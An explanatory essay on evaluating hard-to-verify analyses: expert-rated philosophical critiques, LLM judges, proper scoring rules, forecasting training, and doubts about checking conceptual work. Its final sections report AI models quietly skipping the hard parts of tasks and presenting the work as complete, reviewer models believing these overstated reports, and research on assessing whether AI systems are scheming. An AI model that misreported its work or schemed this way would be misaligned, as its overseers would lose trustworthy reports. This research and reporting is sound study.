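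Nobody can establish whether utilitarianism is true, but a reader can still assess Bob's objections to it. Both are sensible if Alice hasn't addressed them. His first objection, that the theory gives counterintuitive verdicts, is more central to the theory but will always rely on intuition. His second, about infinite cases, is less central but harder to dispute. If Alice had limited the theory to finite cases, the second objection would hardly matter. If she had already discussed the counterintuitive verdicts, the first would be weak if Bob merely stated it.

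Cooper and colleagues claim that people find arguments easier to grade than conclusions, especially when they can see the surrounding debate. They say this is hard to justify theoretically, so they point to the history of philosophy. Philosophers have settled few of their large debates, yet opponents often agree on which arguments are important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. This is better evidence about famous arguments, which philosophers have discussed for decades, than about new ones, such as a recent objection to a memo.

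### Seven ratings for each critique

The dataset is called LMCA, for Language Model Conceptual Argumentation. Each item consists of a position text, a critique of it, and at least one expert's ratings of the critique. The ratings run from 0 to 1:

- **Centrality**: how much of the position would collapse if the claims under attack were false.
- **Strength**: how far the critique refutes those claims.
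- **Correctness**: what proportion of the critique is true.
- **Clarity**: how well a careful reader can pin down what the critique means.
- **Dead weight**: how much of the text contributes nothing to the argument.
- **Single issue**: whether the critique sticks to one point.
- **Overall**: how good the critique is, starting from strength times centrality and adjusting for insight, errors and padding.

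One position text claims to derive an "ought" from an "is", a moral conclusion from purely factual premises:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One critique objects that premise 1 already contains an "ought". Another objects that premise 2 does. Three experts rated both:

| Rating | "Premise 1 contains an ought" | "Premise 2 contains an ought" |
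|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Strength | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Correctness | 0.20, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Clarity | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.90, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Dead weight | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 |
| Single issue | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Overall | 0.00, 0.00, 0.05 | 0.95, 1.00, 1.00 |

The first critique fails because premise 1 is only about what Aunt Dahlia thinks and could be true even if nobody ought to do anything. Premise 2 does imply a moral claim, because if everything she believes is true, then people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do. A reader can see this without deciding whether some better argument gets from "is" to "ought".

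Rating correctness and strength separately helps identify empty outputs. A critique can be entirely correct but have no strength, for example because it makes only very weak claims, and a judge who looked only for errors would pass it. Suppose a position recommends a policy because of some advantage, and the critic replies that the policy could have downsides but names none. That is true, but anyone who favours the policy already knows it, so under the rubric it should probably get a strength of 0. A remark that the position ignores "the nuanced complexities of the issue" counts as dead weight unless the critic says which complexities and why they matter.

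### Why strength and centrality are multiplied

Another position text praises approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, because it lets them be honest without having to think strategically. A critique describes a voter who likes A and B almost equally and hates C. If C might win, she should vote for both A and B. If C has no chance, she should vote only for A, so she has to think strategically after all. Four experts rated this critique, and the third column multiplies their first two ratings:

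| Rater | Centrality | Strength | Product | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Finnveden | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Nguyen | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Oesterheld | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

Finnveden and Nguyen seem to disagree sharply about strength, but their products are close. The critique could be making a minor point very well or a more important point less well, and it isn't clear from the text which. Cooper and colleagues found this ambiguity so common that they don't try to resolve it and use only the product, which estimates how much of the position the critique refutes. A product of 0.25 means that someone who had found the position convincing should lose a quarter of their confidence in it.

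The product also stays the same when a critic adds an argument that fails. Suppose a critic refutes a claim that half the position depends on, for a centrality of 0.5 and a strength of 1. If the critic then attacks the other half without success, centrality rises to 1 and strength falls to 0.5, so the product is still 0.5. The unrelated fact about roof tiles that made a memo stronger in the ranking by entailment would add nothing to this product and would count as dead weight.

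### How far the experts agree

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the dataset had grown to 560 position texts, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the critiques. At most 679 critiques can have a second rating, so more than half have only one rater, and agreement with the experts on those critiques means agreement with one person.

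To find out how much the ratings depend on the rater, four people rated the same 52 critiques of 19 positions. A fifth person rated the first 43 and a sixth rated the first 23. They worked without seeing each other's ratings, then discussed their disagreements in seven to eight hours of meetings. They were supposed to change a rating only if a reason persuaded them, not just because others disagreed.

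Cooper and colleagues measured the distance between two sets of ratings as a weighted average of their differences on the 0-to-1 scale, with the overall rating counting for half. The raters' average distances from the group's final ratings ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 after it. GPT-5, the best model at the time, was at 0.169. Cooper had also rechecked most of her own ratings before the discussion, which reduced her distance from 0.123 to 0.077. Much of the initial disagreement may therefore have come from carelessness or misreading, which a second look can fix.

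In one case, raters largely agreed on the strength of a critique although they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct. The theory predicts this, but it is only one case. The test produced no comparable figure for disagreement about conclusions, so it doesn't show how much easier arguments are to grade than conclusions. The raters were the researchers and two colleagues, and Cooper et al. accept that other raters might have given different results.

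Three large disagreements remained after the meetings. One was about how to interpret a text, and another was about an intuition. The third was about a proposal that the state make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, relocating households if quotas fail. The critique was that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. All four raters gave this a centrality of 1, but their overall ratings were 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70. They couldn't agree on whether someone who proposes forced relocation has already taken that objection into account. Policy memos often propose measures with drawbacks that the writer may or may not have considered, so this problem would probably come up more often with them than with arguments about fictional characters.

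Grading a critique can also require judging a contentious conclusion. If a position depends on the existence of God and the critique denies that God exists, a rater can't grade the critique's strength without taking a side. Cooper and colleagues found that this caused much less disagreement than differences of interpretation did.

### Scoring a judge against the experts

These ratings can be used to test an LLM judge, a language model that grades outputs. The judge is scored on how closely its rating of Bob's objection matches the experts' rating. The test therefore uses a reference answer for how good the objection is, although none exists for whether utilitarianism is true.

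The main measure in the 2025 paper is the weighted pairwise ranking error. Take two critiques of the same position, and let r₁ and r₂ be the experts' overall ratings, with r₁ greater than r₂. The judge's loss is:

- 0 if it also rates the first critique higher;
- (r₁ − r₂)/2 if it rates them equally;
- r₁ − r₂ if it rates the second critique higher.

The losses are averaged over all pairs for a position, and then over positions. Cooper rated the two Aunt Dahlia critiques 1.00 and 0.00, so a judge that prefers the lower-rated one receives a loss of 1.00. If the ratings were 0.45 and 0.43, the loss for the same mistake would be 0.02, since such a small difference may be noise.

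Mean squared error, a simpler measure, would reward judges that rate every critique the same. When Cooper and colleagues tried it, only a few frontier models did better than a judge that gives every critique the dataset's average rating, slightly above 0.3. Under the ranking error, such a judge ties every pair and always receives half the maximum penalty. Random ratings had an error of 0.173, and GPT-5's ratings had an error of 0.080.

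The ranking error also has a limitation, because a judge can put critiques in the right order and still be unable to recognise a worthless one on its own. Claude Opus 4 gave the bad Aunt Dahlia critique an overall rating of 0.9, on the grounds that a belief about "ought" brings an "ought" into premise 1. If it had given the good critique 0.95, its ranking error on the pair would have been zero.

The current leaderboard uses a different measure. According to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, the LMCA score is 100 times the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average ratings. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, even an ideal judge would reach a correlation of only about 0.85.

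### Consistent answers that say nothing

A second test by the same team, ACCoRD, needs no expert ratings of the answers. It measures whether a model's reported probabilities and preferences on conceptual questions are consistent with each other. For example, one copy of a model gives the probability of A and another gives the probability of "A and B". If the second number is higher, the two answers contradict each other, by the same rule that made S3 at most as probable as S2. The dataset contains nearly 14,000 consistency constraints of 18 types, and the researchers checked and approved 567 by hand.

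Failing this test is bad news about a model's reasoning, but passing it doesn't show that the model knows anything. Let A be S2, the forecast of a 15% cut in traffic, and let B be "buses will run faster". Here are two invented reporters:

| Claim | Reporter 1 | Reporter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| A and B | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| A, but not B | 0.25 | 0.10 |

Reporter 1 treats A and B as two independent coin tosses. The resulting probabilities are consistent with each other, but anyone could produce them without knowing which city the memo is about. Reporter 2 has studied the traffic data but mistakenly rates "A and B" as more likely than A. The council would still learn more from Reporter 2.

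A similar measure for true-or-false answers has the same weakness. *BaRDa* (2023), a dataset for separating a model's factual accuracy from its reasoning, measures how often a model answers "true" to the premises of an inference but not to its conclusion, and subtracts that rate from 1. A model that answers "true" to every statement therefore gets a perfect score of 1.

ACCoRD makes up 20% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which the team published in August 2026. LMCA makes up 60%, and the other 20% comes from DTBench, a set of 407 multiple-choice questions. Epoch AI describes these as questions with objectively correct answers about decisions that carry information about how similar agents, such as copies of oneself, will behave. A score of 0 on the index corresponds to random guessing. With ceilings of 85 for LMCA and about 100 for the other two, the highest score one could expect is

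0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

On August 10, 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 ± 2.1 on the index. The best scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expected LMCA to start saturating within about a year. The index only partly measures how well models grade arguments. A model that reported perfectly consistent but uninformative probabilities would get 20 points from ACCoRD alone, and one model already answers 98% of DTBench questions correctly.

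### Training a judge on the ratings

Expert ratings can be used to train a judge as well as to test one. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an experiment with Qwen 3.6-27B, an open-weight model much weaker at this task than the best ones. The model read a position and a critique and answered with a single digit from 0 to 9. Its rating was the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability it gave each. Training moved those probabilities towards a bell curve around the expert's rating. Without the curve, the model could match a middling rating by splitting its probability between 0 and 9.

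The researchers repeated this with five divisions of the data into training and test sets. The trained model beat the original on all five and closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8. On one division, with only 343 training critiques, the ranking error fell from 0.111 to 0.076. Training for longer on even fewer critiques reduced it to 0.053.

The gain came mostly from spotting bad critiques, many of them written by models. One test set contained 58 model-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. Before training, the judge rated 29% of them 0.9 or higher, compared with 10% of 42 human-written critiques with equally low expert ratings. After training, it rated none in either group that high. This is useful for filtering out fluent but empty objections, but it is weaker evidence that the judge can tell a good critique from a very good one.

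The judge might also have learned to recognise a style. In LMCA, model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, while the long ones the researchers wrote are almost always strong. Cooper and colleagues warned in 2025 that a model could score well by picking up on such differences. They also used other LLM judges to find critiques that are hard to grade, which may make the original model look weaker than it is.

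To test for this, the researchers had the judge rate rewritten versions of the critiques. The improvement persisted, so the judge hadn't just memorised particular wording, though cues that survive rewriting could still explain part of the gain. On Mandarin translations, the trained model did worse than the original on two of the five divisions, but longer training produced a clear improvement on the one division where the researchers tried it. The researchers expect reward hacking to be a major challenge if other models are trained to get high ratings from this judge.

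### What the ratings would reveal about the memo

LMCA grades critiques, but the council wants to know whether the memo itself is empty. Suppose the memo contains only S0, that the charge may affect traffic. S0 holds whatever happens, so no critique can lower anyone's confidence in it, and strength times centrality is 0 for every critique. Even the complaint that S0 doesn't help the council decide gets 0, because under the rubric raters read a position fairly literally and don't add a conclusion that it doesn't state. If the council ranked memos by how well they withstand criticism, this memo would come first.

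The result changes if the memo adds "so the city should introduce the charge". A critic can now point out that S0 would be just as true if traffic rose, so it gives the city no reason to introduce the charge. That critique is central and strong. Grading critiques can therefore expose an empty claim when another part of the memo depends on it. The council could make this more likely by requiring every memo to end with a recommendation.

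Factual claims are a bigger difficulty. Suppose the memo bases its 15% forecast on a neighbouring city, and a critic replies that the neighbouring city opened a metro line in the same year. If true, this badly damages the forecast. But when an empirical claim is hard to verify, the rubric lets raters rely on their own uninformed estimate of whether it is true. That may do little harm in a debate about utilitarianism, but the value of this critique depends on whether the metro line opened that year, so somebody would have to look it up.

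## The case for scoring an analysis by the predictions it makes

A critic can look up when the neighbouring city opened its metro line, but not whether the charge will cut traffic by 15%. Traffic counts taken a year after the charge starts will show whether it did. An analysis that nobody can verify today can still be graded later if it contains predictions.

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes time as a source of supervision, because events resolve without anyone having to label them. It contrasts outcomes, which provide new evidence, with LLM judges, which reread the information the forecaster already had and can bring their own biases into the rewards.

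### Turning the memo into questions

The first step is to find claims that some observable result would contradict. S0, "the charge may affect traffic", contains no such claim. A charitable reader could turn it into the question "Will traffic either fall or not fall?", but every analyst would answer yes with certainty.

S2 makes a prediction, but it is too vague to score. "Traffic" could mean cars entering the centre or kilometres driven in the whole city, and "within a year" doesn't specify which months to compare. A usable version would be: "In the twelfth month after the charge starts, will the city's entry counters record at least 15% fewer cars than in the same calendar month before it started?" The question also needs a named source for the counts and a rule for what happens if the counters break.

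The analyst then has to give a probability, because "will" could mean anything from "probably" to "certainly". R, the recommendation to build bus lanes instead, contains no prediction about the charge, but the council can ask its writer the same question. The council then has two probabilities for the same event and can compare two memos that the solver couldn't rank. It can score the probabilities only if it introduces the charge.

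Grading is much harder when the writer has skipped this preparation. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a prose scenario of AI development, in 2025 and graded its first predictions in early 2026 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The scenario had predicted a score of 85% on a coding benchmark by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. Overall, the group estimated that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace. It also graded its own prediction that AI agents would "struggle to get widespread usage", and wrote, "This seems correct".

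Language models can now do most of the preparation. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) started with 2,500 texts. Most were news articles, but 500 explained the reasoning behind forecasts of company revenue, which makes them fairly similar to policy memos. Agents with web access drafted 14,073 questions and added precise criteria for resolving them. Other agents then removed duplicates and any question that looked ambiguous, hard to resolve or not worth researching, which left 1,499.

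A few months later, other agents looked up the outcomes. An expert checked 100 of these outcomes and found four errors. The expert also judged that three of the 100 questions had no valid answer, compared with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus, a forecasting platform where people write the questions. The agents had most trouble confirming that something obscure had not happened, because a lack of search results proves little. Forecasters who rated a sample of the questions accepted about 75%, but called 17% trivial or uninteresting and 8% flawed.

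### Scores that reward honest probabilities

Suppose the council scored analysts by the probability they gave to whatever happened. An analyst who believes S2 has a probability of 0.8 and reports q would expect

0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q,

which is highest at q = 1. This score pays analysts to claim certainty.

A proper scoring rule avoids this, because its expected value is best when forecasters report their true probabilities. Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The two most common proper rules are:

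- the **Brier score**, (q − y)², where lower is better;
- the **logarithmic score**, y log q + (1 − y) log(1 − q), where higher is better. This is just the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome.

If the true probability is p, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The analyst cannot change the second term and makes the first zero only by reporting q = p. With natural logarithms, the expected logarithmic score has slope p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above p, so the best report is again p.

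An analyst who gives a probability of 0 to something that happens gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, and a logarithmic score of minus infinity. In practice, forecasting platforms don't accept probabilities of exactly 0 or 1.

### Information as gain over a baseline

To measure what the council learned, we can subtract the score of a baseline forecast, which is what the council would have believed without the memo. With logarithms to base 2, the difference is in bits. Suppose the council starts at 0.5 and the memo says 0.8. If traffic falls by at least 15%, the memo earns log₂(0.8/0.5) = 0.68 bits. If it doesn't, the memo loses 1.32 bits, since log₂(0.2/0.5) = −1.32. If the 0.8 is calibrated, meaning that events given this probability happen 80% of the time, the expected gain is

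0.8 × 0.68 − 0.2 × 1.32 = 0.28 bits.

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* works through the same example in hundredths of a bit. Here are the gains for other reports when the true probability is 0.8:

| Reported probability | Gain if it happens | Gain if it doesn't | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.49 | −0.74 | 0.24 |
| 0.80 | 0.68 | −1.32 | 0.28 |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | −2.32 | 0.21 |
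| 0.99 | 0.99 | −5.64 | −0.34 |

An analyst who always reports 0.50 always scores zero. An analyst who exaggerates 0.8 to 0.99 scores highest if traffic falls, but on average leaves the council worse off than if it had ignored the memo. S0 also scores zero, because the council already gave it a probability of 1 and log₂(1/1) = 0.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. About 29% of the questions that Bosse and colleagues generated resolved "yes". A forecaster who answered 0.29 every time, without reading the questions, would gain 0.13 bits per question over a baseline of 0.5 and nothing over a baseline of 0.29. Likewise, if the council already knew that 80% of similar charges had cut traffic by 15%, it would learn nothing from the memo's 0.8. When a text gives no probabilities, graders have to estimate the baseline intuitively. In *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far*, the evaluator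 rated each claim in an older scenario from 0 to 2 for correctness and from 1 to 5 for difficulty, where 1 meant that people generally knew it already.

The forecaster who always answers 0.29 would be perfectly calibrated, so good calibration alone doesn't show that forecasts are informative. Bosse and colleagues therefore split the Brier score into calibration and refinement. Refinement measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't, so the constant forecaster's would be zero. GPT-5 Mini was slightly better calibrated than GPT-5, but GPT-5 had better refinement and the better overall score.

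Like Popper's comparison, scoring a yes-or-no question gives no credit for a near miss. The council can reduce this problem by asking about several thresholds, such as 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, and averaging the scores.

Scoring an analysis by its predictions can't remove much of the effect of luck. Suppose a certain kind of event happens 70% of the time, and one analyst always gives it a probability of 0.7 while another always gives it 0.6. The first has the better expected logarithmic score, but it takes about 350 independent questions before the expected difference is twice its standard error. A memo might contain six predictions, and a recession could make all of them wrong at once. The method is therefore better for grading an analyst's track record than a single memo.

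### Training forecasters on outcomes

Language models can build a track record quickly, because they can answer thousands of questions about events that happened after their training data ends. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues trained the open-weight model Qwen3-32B on 5,120 such questions. They gave it only news from before a cutoff date and used the logarithmic score as its reward. On 293 Metaculus questions, its Brier score improved by 27%, from 0.247 to 0.179, and its calibration error halved.

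When the scores are converted to bits, the untrained model lost 0.04 per question compared with answering 0.5 every time, and the trained model gained 0.17. But only about 30% of Metaculus's yes-or-no questions resolve "yes". If that holds for these 293 questions, answering 0.3 every time would have gained 0.12 bits per question. Much of what the model learned may be that most proposed events don't happen.

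A later experiment gives a clearer answer because it reports the base rate. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B on the same 7,076 questions separately with each of five proper scoring rules. They tested it on 965 other questions, of which 28.5% resolved "yes". The last column below converts their logarithmic scores into the gain over always giving a probability of 0.285. Ranking is the chance that an event that happened got a higher probability than one that didn't.

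| Training reward | Brier score | Calibration error | Ranking | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 0.06 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 0.12 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 0.11 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 0.06 |

Training with the logarithmic score doubled the gain over the base rate. Most of the improvement was in calibration, and ranking improved only a little. Beta(8,8) is also proper, but it puts most of its weight on forecasts near 0.5 and hardly distinguishes 0.05 from 0.15, a distinction that matters when most events don't happen. The other two rules gained 0.10 and 0.11 bits. The main comparison used one training run per rule, so the small differences between the logarithmic and Brier results may be chance.

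A proper scoring rule can even train a model to give uninformative answers. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used open-ended questions, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. One language model drafted about 745,000 questions from 248,000 news articles, and another filtered and edited them, leaving 52,183. The filtering mattered because over 40% of the questions selected at an intermediate stage contained their own answer.

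The model being trained gives an answer and a probability q that the answer is right. It scores 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong. If the answer's true probability of being right is p, the expected score is 2pq − q², which is highest at q = p, where it equals p². A guess with a 5% chance of being right, given with q = 0.05, has an expected score of only 0.0025, while answering "Unknown" with a probability of 0 scores 0. Because guessing gained so little, the model trained on this score answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time.

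Chandak and colleagues fixed this by adding a full point for every right answer. The same 5% guess is then worth 0.0525, and reporting q = p is still the best policy. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, and accuracy rose. Rewarding accuracy alone produced a model so overconfident that it scored worse than one that always gave its answers a probability of 0.

These experiments all used events that had already happened, so researchers had to guard against leaked answers. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by using questions about the next day. Every evening, a model researches and answers a batch of new questions. A day later, the system looks up the outcomes, calculates the rewards and updates the model. Three open models improved over successive rounds. One sample question is about the next high temperature in Dallas, but with S2, each round would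 take at least a year.

### How good the best forecasters are

Whether models forecast well depends on what they are compared with. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replayed 230 past events from the prediction market Polymarket for 12 models, which could search only the news available at each date. The search tools helped every model, but none was as accurate as the market's prices at the time. The best model had a Brier score of 0.546, against 0.498 for the market. These scores aren't comparable with those above because most of the questions had more than two options.

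ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on events that haven't happened yet. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in July 2026. But the human forecasts date from 2024, and the institute extrapolates from them. Good Judgment, the company behind the superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems have kept improving while the human baseline has not been updated.

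### Forecasting what a policy will do

The evidence closest to the council's problem comes from economics. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, took the plans that researchers register before a study and had language models turn them into numerical questions, such as how much a change in a shop's pricing will alter the chance that a visitor buys something. The models drafted 14,103 questions without seeing the results, and Vivalt matched 5,307 of them to results in 39 papers. After converting the results to a common scale and removing poor matches, Vivalt analysed 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

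Each model forecast only results published after its knowledge cutoff, without web access. The newest, GPT-6 Astra, was tested on 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical spread of the outcome among the people studied. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. It beat both baselines, but neither requires knowledge of the particular policy.

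The models also gave a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the range contained the result between 75% and 83% of the time. Results with wider ranges tended to be harder to predict, so a council could use the width of the ranges to see which parts of a forecast to distrust.

More than 60% of the questions were never matched to a result, even though economists write these plans partly to commit themselves to outcomes in advance. The share would probably be higher for a policy memo. Most of the studies were randomised experiments, which measure what the policy caused, whereas the council's counters would show only that traffic fell, perhaps because of a recession. Even a series of good scores wouldn't show that the analyst's explanation had improved the forecasts.

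## The case that the checks fail outside formal and executable domains

With all three methods, someone still has to judge what "authenticated" means in a given context, how much of a position an objection undermines, or whether a run of good forecasts supports the explanation behind them. Sceptics think these judgements are the hard part. People tend to err in the same direction on some of them, so more checking by similar people makes everyone more confident without correcting the errors.

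Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, make this case about AI safety research. A leading proposal is for AI agents to do more and more of the research into keeping their successors safe. This work would produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next system is not scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden objective. Like the council's memo, the assessment combines many studies into one argument that nobody can run or prove. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the assessment could be badly overconfident even if no agent sabotages the work.

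### Judgements that go wrong in one direction

A task is crisp if success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on it, as with a mathematical proof. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, people can recognize a picture of a bus even though few could define what makes it one. The problem is fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through a medium called the aether, although they had little evidence for it. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

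Systematic error is a worse problem than disagreement alone. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) recounts how NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, twice sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. A conference can reduce this noise by adding reviewers, but adding reviewers doesn't correct an error they all share. Asking a hundred more physicists in 1880 wouldn't have corrected the belief in the aether, because they shared it. The raters of conceptual arguments likewise reduced their noise by discussing their disagreements, but their agreement can't reveal a shared bias.

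Training makes a shared bias worse. If developers reward an agent for work that reviewers approve, the remaining errors will mostly be ones that reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues also expect errors that no reviewer would think to look for. For example, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the file name of a test for scheming, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

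### What is left after splitting the task

The obvious remedy is to split a hard judgement into easy ones. The Entailment Graph does this by judging one difference between formulas at a time, and a rater can do the same by grading an objection to utilitarianism instead of utilitarianism as a whole.

Bowkis and colleagues reply that some of the pieces will be fuzzy too. To assess whether the next AI system is scheming, someone must judge how relevant an experiment on a different, specially prepared model is. The council's memo has the same problem. An analyst could split it into thirty claims, and a clerk could look up twenty-nine of them, such as the price of the charge, the number of cameras and the traffic counts in the other city. Most of the forecast depends on the remaining claim, that drivers here will react as drivers did there, and splitting the memo has not made that claim easier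 to judge.

They grant that splitting a task still helps when each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but they leave open how often that is true in safety research. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, describes a case where the pieces probably aren't easier to judge. A huge team of untrained crowd workers would struggle to evaluate a new result in string theory, even if someone divided the task into many parts and AIs debated the relevant points in front of them.

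### Four studies that are wrong together

According to Bowkis and colleagues, the council can also fail when it puts the pieces together, even if every piece has been judged correctly.

Suppose the memo cites four studies of other cities. Each concludes that a charge like this one cuts traffic by at least 15%, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the probability that all four are wrong is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000.

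Now say that all four rely on the same traffic model, and there is a 5% chance that this model exaggerates drivers' reactions enough to make every one of them wrong. Each study should still be wrong 10% of the time overall. So its chance x of going wrong for some reason of its own, when the model is sound, must satisfy

0.05 + 0.95x = 0.10,

which gives x ≈ 0.053. The chance that all four are wrong is then

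0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053⁴ ≈ 0.05,

or once in 20. That is 500 times as often as before, although no individual study has become less reliable.

The next table varies the shared risk. For the last column, the council starts at 50% and a wrong study reports the opposite of the truth.

| Chance that the shared model misleads all four | All four wrong | Council's confidence after all four agree |
|---|---|---|
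| 0% | 0.01% | 99.98% |
| 1% | 1.01% | 98.5% |
| 5% | 5.00% | 93.9% |
| 10% | 10.00% | 90.0% |

A single study would already have brought the council to 90%, so in the bottom row the other three add nothing. More studies don't help much either. With a shared risk of 5%, the council reaches only 91.7% after ten unanimous studies, which is lower than after four. If the model were sound, at least one of the ten would dissent about 42% of the time for reasons of its own, so unanimity begins to suggest the shared fault.

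In another ten-paper example, from Bowkis and colleagues, each paper gives evidence that the next system isn't scheming, but all ten assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. They trace such links to the weights and training data that agents share, the biases that human reviewers share, and the methods and assumptions that whole fields share. In Acar and Goldweber's larger test, the same model served as oracle and checker, so both roles shared weights and training data. If the model misread a policy in one role, it could easily misread it in the other.

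An analyst can't always find the links between studies by comparing them two at a time. Three studies could each be wrong half the time, with the number of wrong ones always odd. Any two would then err independently, but all three would be wrong together a quarter of the time, compared with an eighth if the three were fully independent. Citing fewer studies would make the links simpler, but the council would then have to trust whoever picked the important ones.

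### Carlsmith's three kinds of work

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it, regardless of the skill needed to produce it. In "number-go-up" work, the main question is whether a precise measure improved, such as how well a model predicts internet text. In normal science, researchers ask fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was good and whether the hypothesis fits the data, but they can keep testing their answers against new observations or check the mathematics. Carlsmith thinks humanity has a fairly good record in normal science, but that the record gets worse where these checks are weaker, as in neuroscience, where researchers have limited access to the brain, and economics, where they often can't run controlled experiments.

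In conceptual research, evaluators lack both formal checks and empirical tests when they need them. People think about a question, argue, and come to a view, but have no answer to check it against. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it doesn't count because physicists could check Einstein's mathematics and test his predictions.

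On this definition, a claim can change category over time. S2, the 15% forecast, is conceptual on the day the council votes, because nobody can yet check it against the outcome. Once the counters have run for a year, it will be an ordinary empirical claim. Whether the city ought to prefer the charge to bus lanes will always be at least partly conceptual.

Carlsmith calls evaluation weak in these fields because of their record. He accepts that they have made progress and that thinking provides some signal, but disagreement is widespread, persistent and hard to resolve. Like Cooper and colleagues, he accepts that philosophers agree more about quality than about answers. But he finds the remaining disagreement about quality large enough to be a reason for pessimism, so he differs from Cooper and colleagues mainly over how much agreement is enough.

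He adds that a detailed, consistent account proves much less if its source could easily have invented it. A detective may believe Bob's alibi partly because Bob seems unlikely to be able to invent such a story. A council that takes a thorough-looking memo as a sign of thorough work makes the same inference, but a language model can produce the look of thoroughness in seconds.

### Less effort where nobody can check

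There is some evidence that models already behave differently when checking is hard. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt reports that when he used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on difficult projects, they often stopped early, skipped the harder parts and wrote up the result as if it were complete. On conceptual and writing tasks that are very hard to check, they "seem to barely try at all". His impression is that models are improving faster at making work look good than at doing it.

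Using a second copy of the model as a reviewer helped, but the reviewer sometimes believed write-ups that overstated what the first copy had achieved. This occasionally happened even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer exactly what kind of cheating to look for. Reviewers' scores could also be a surprisingly poor measure of real progress, partly because runs that cheated looked better despite accomplishing less.

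This is one person's experience, mostly with two models that newer ones have replaced, on tasks chosen to be hard. Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year, but thought similar ones would very likely persist where experts disagree and no program can check the work.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. It cites an experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all the engineering without human help. The original authors graded the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, though they knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. A run with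 a different model on one of the questions failed in much the same way.

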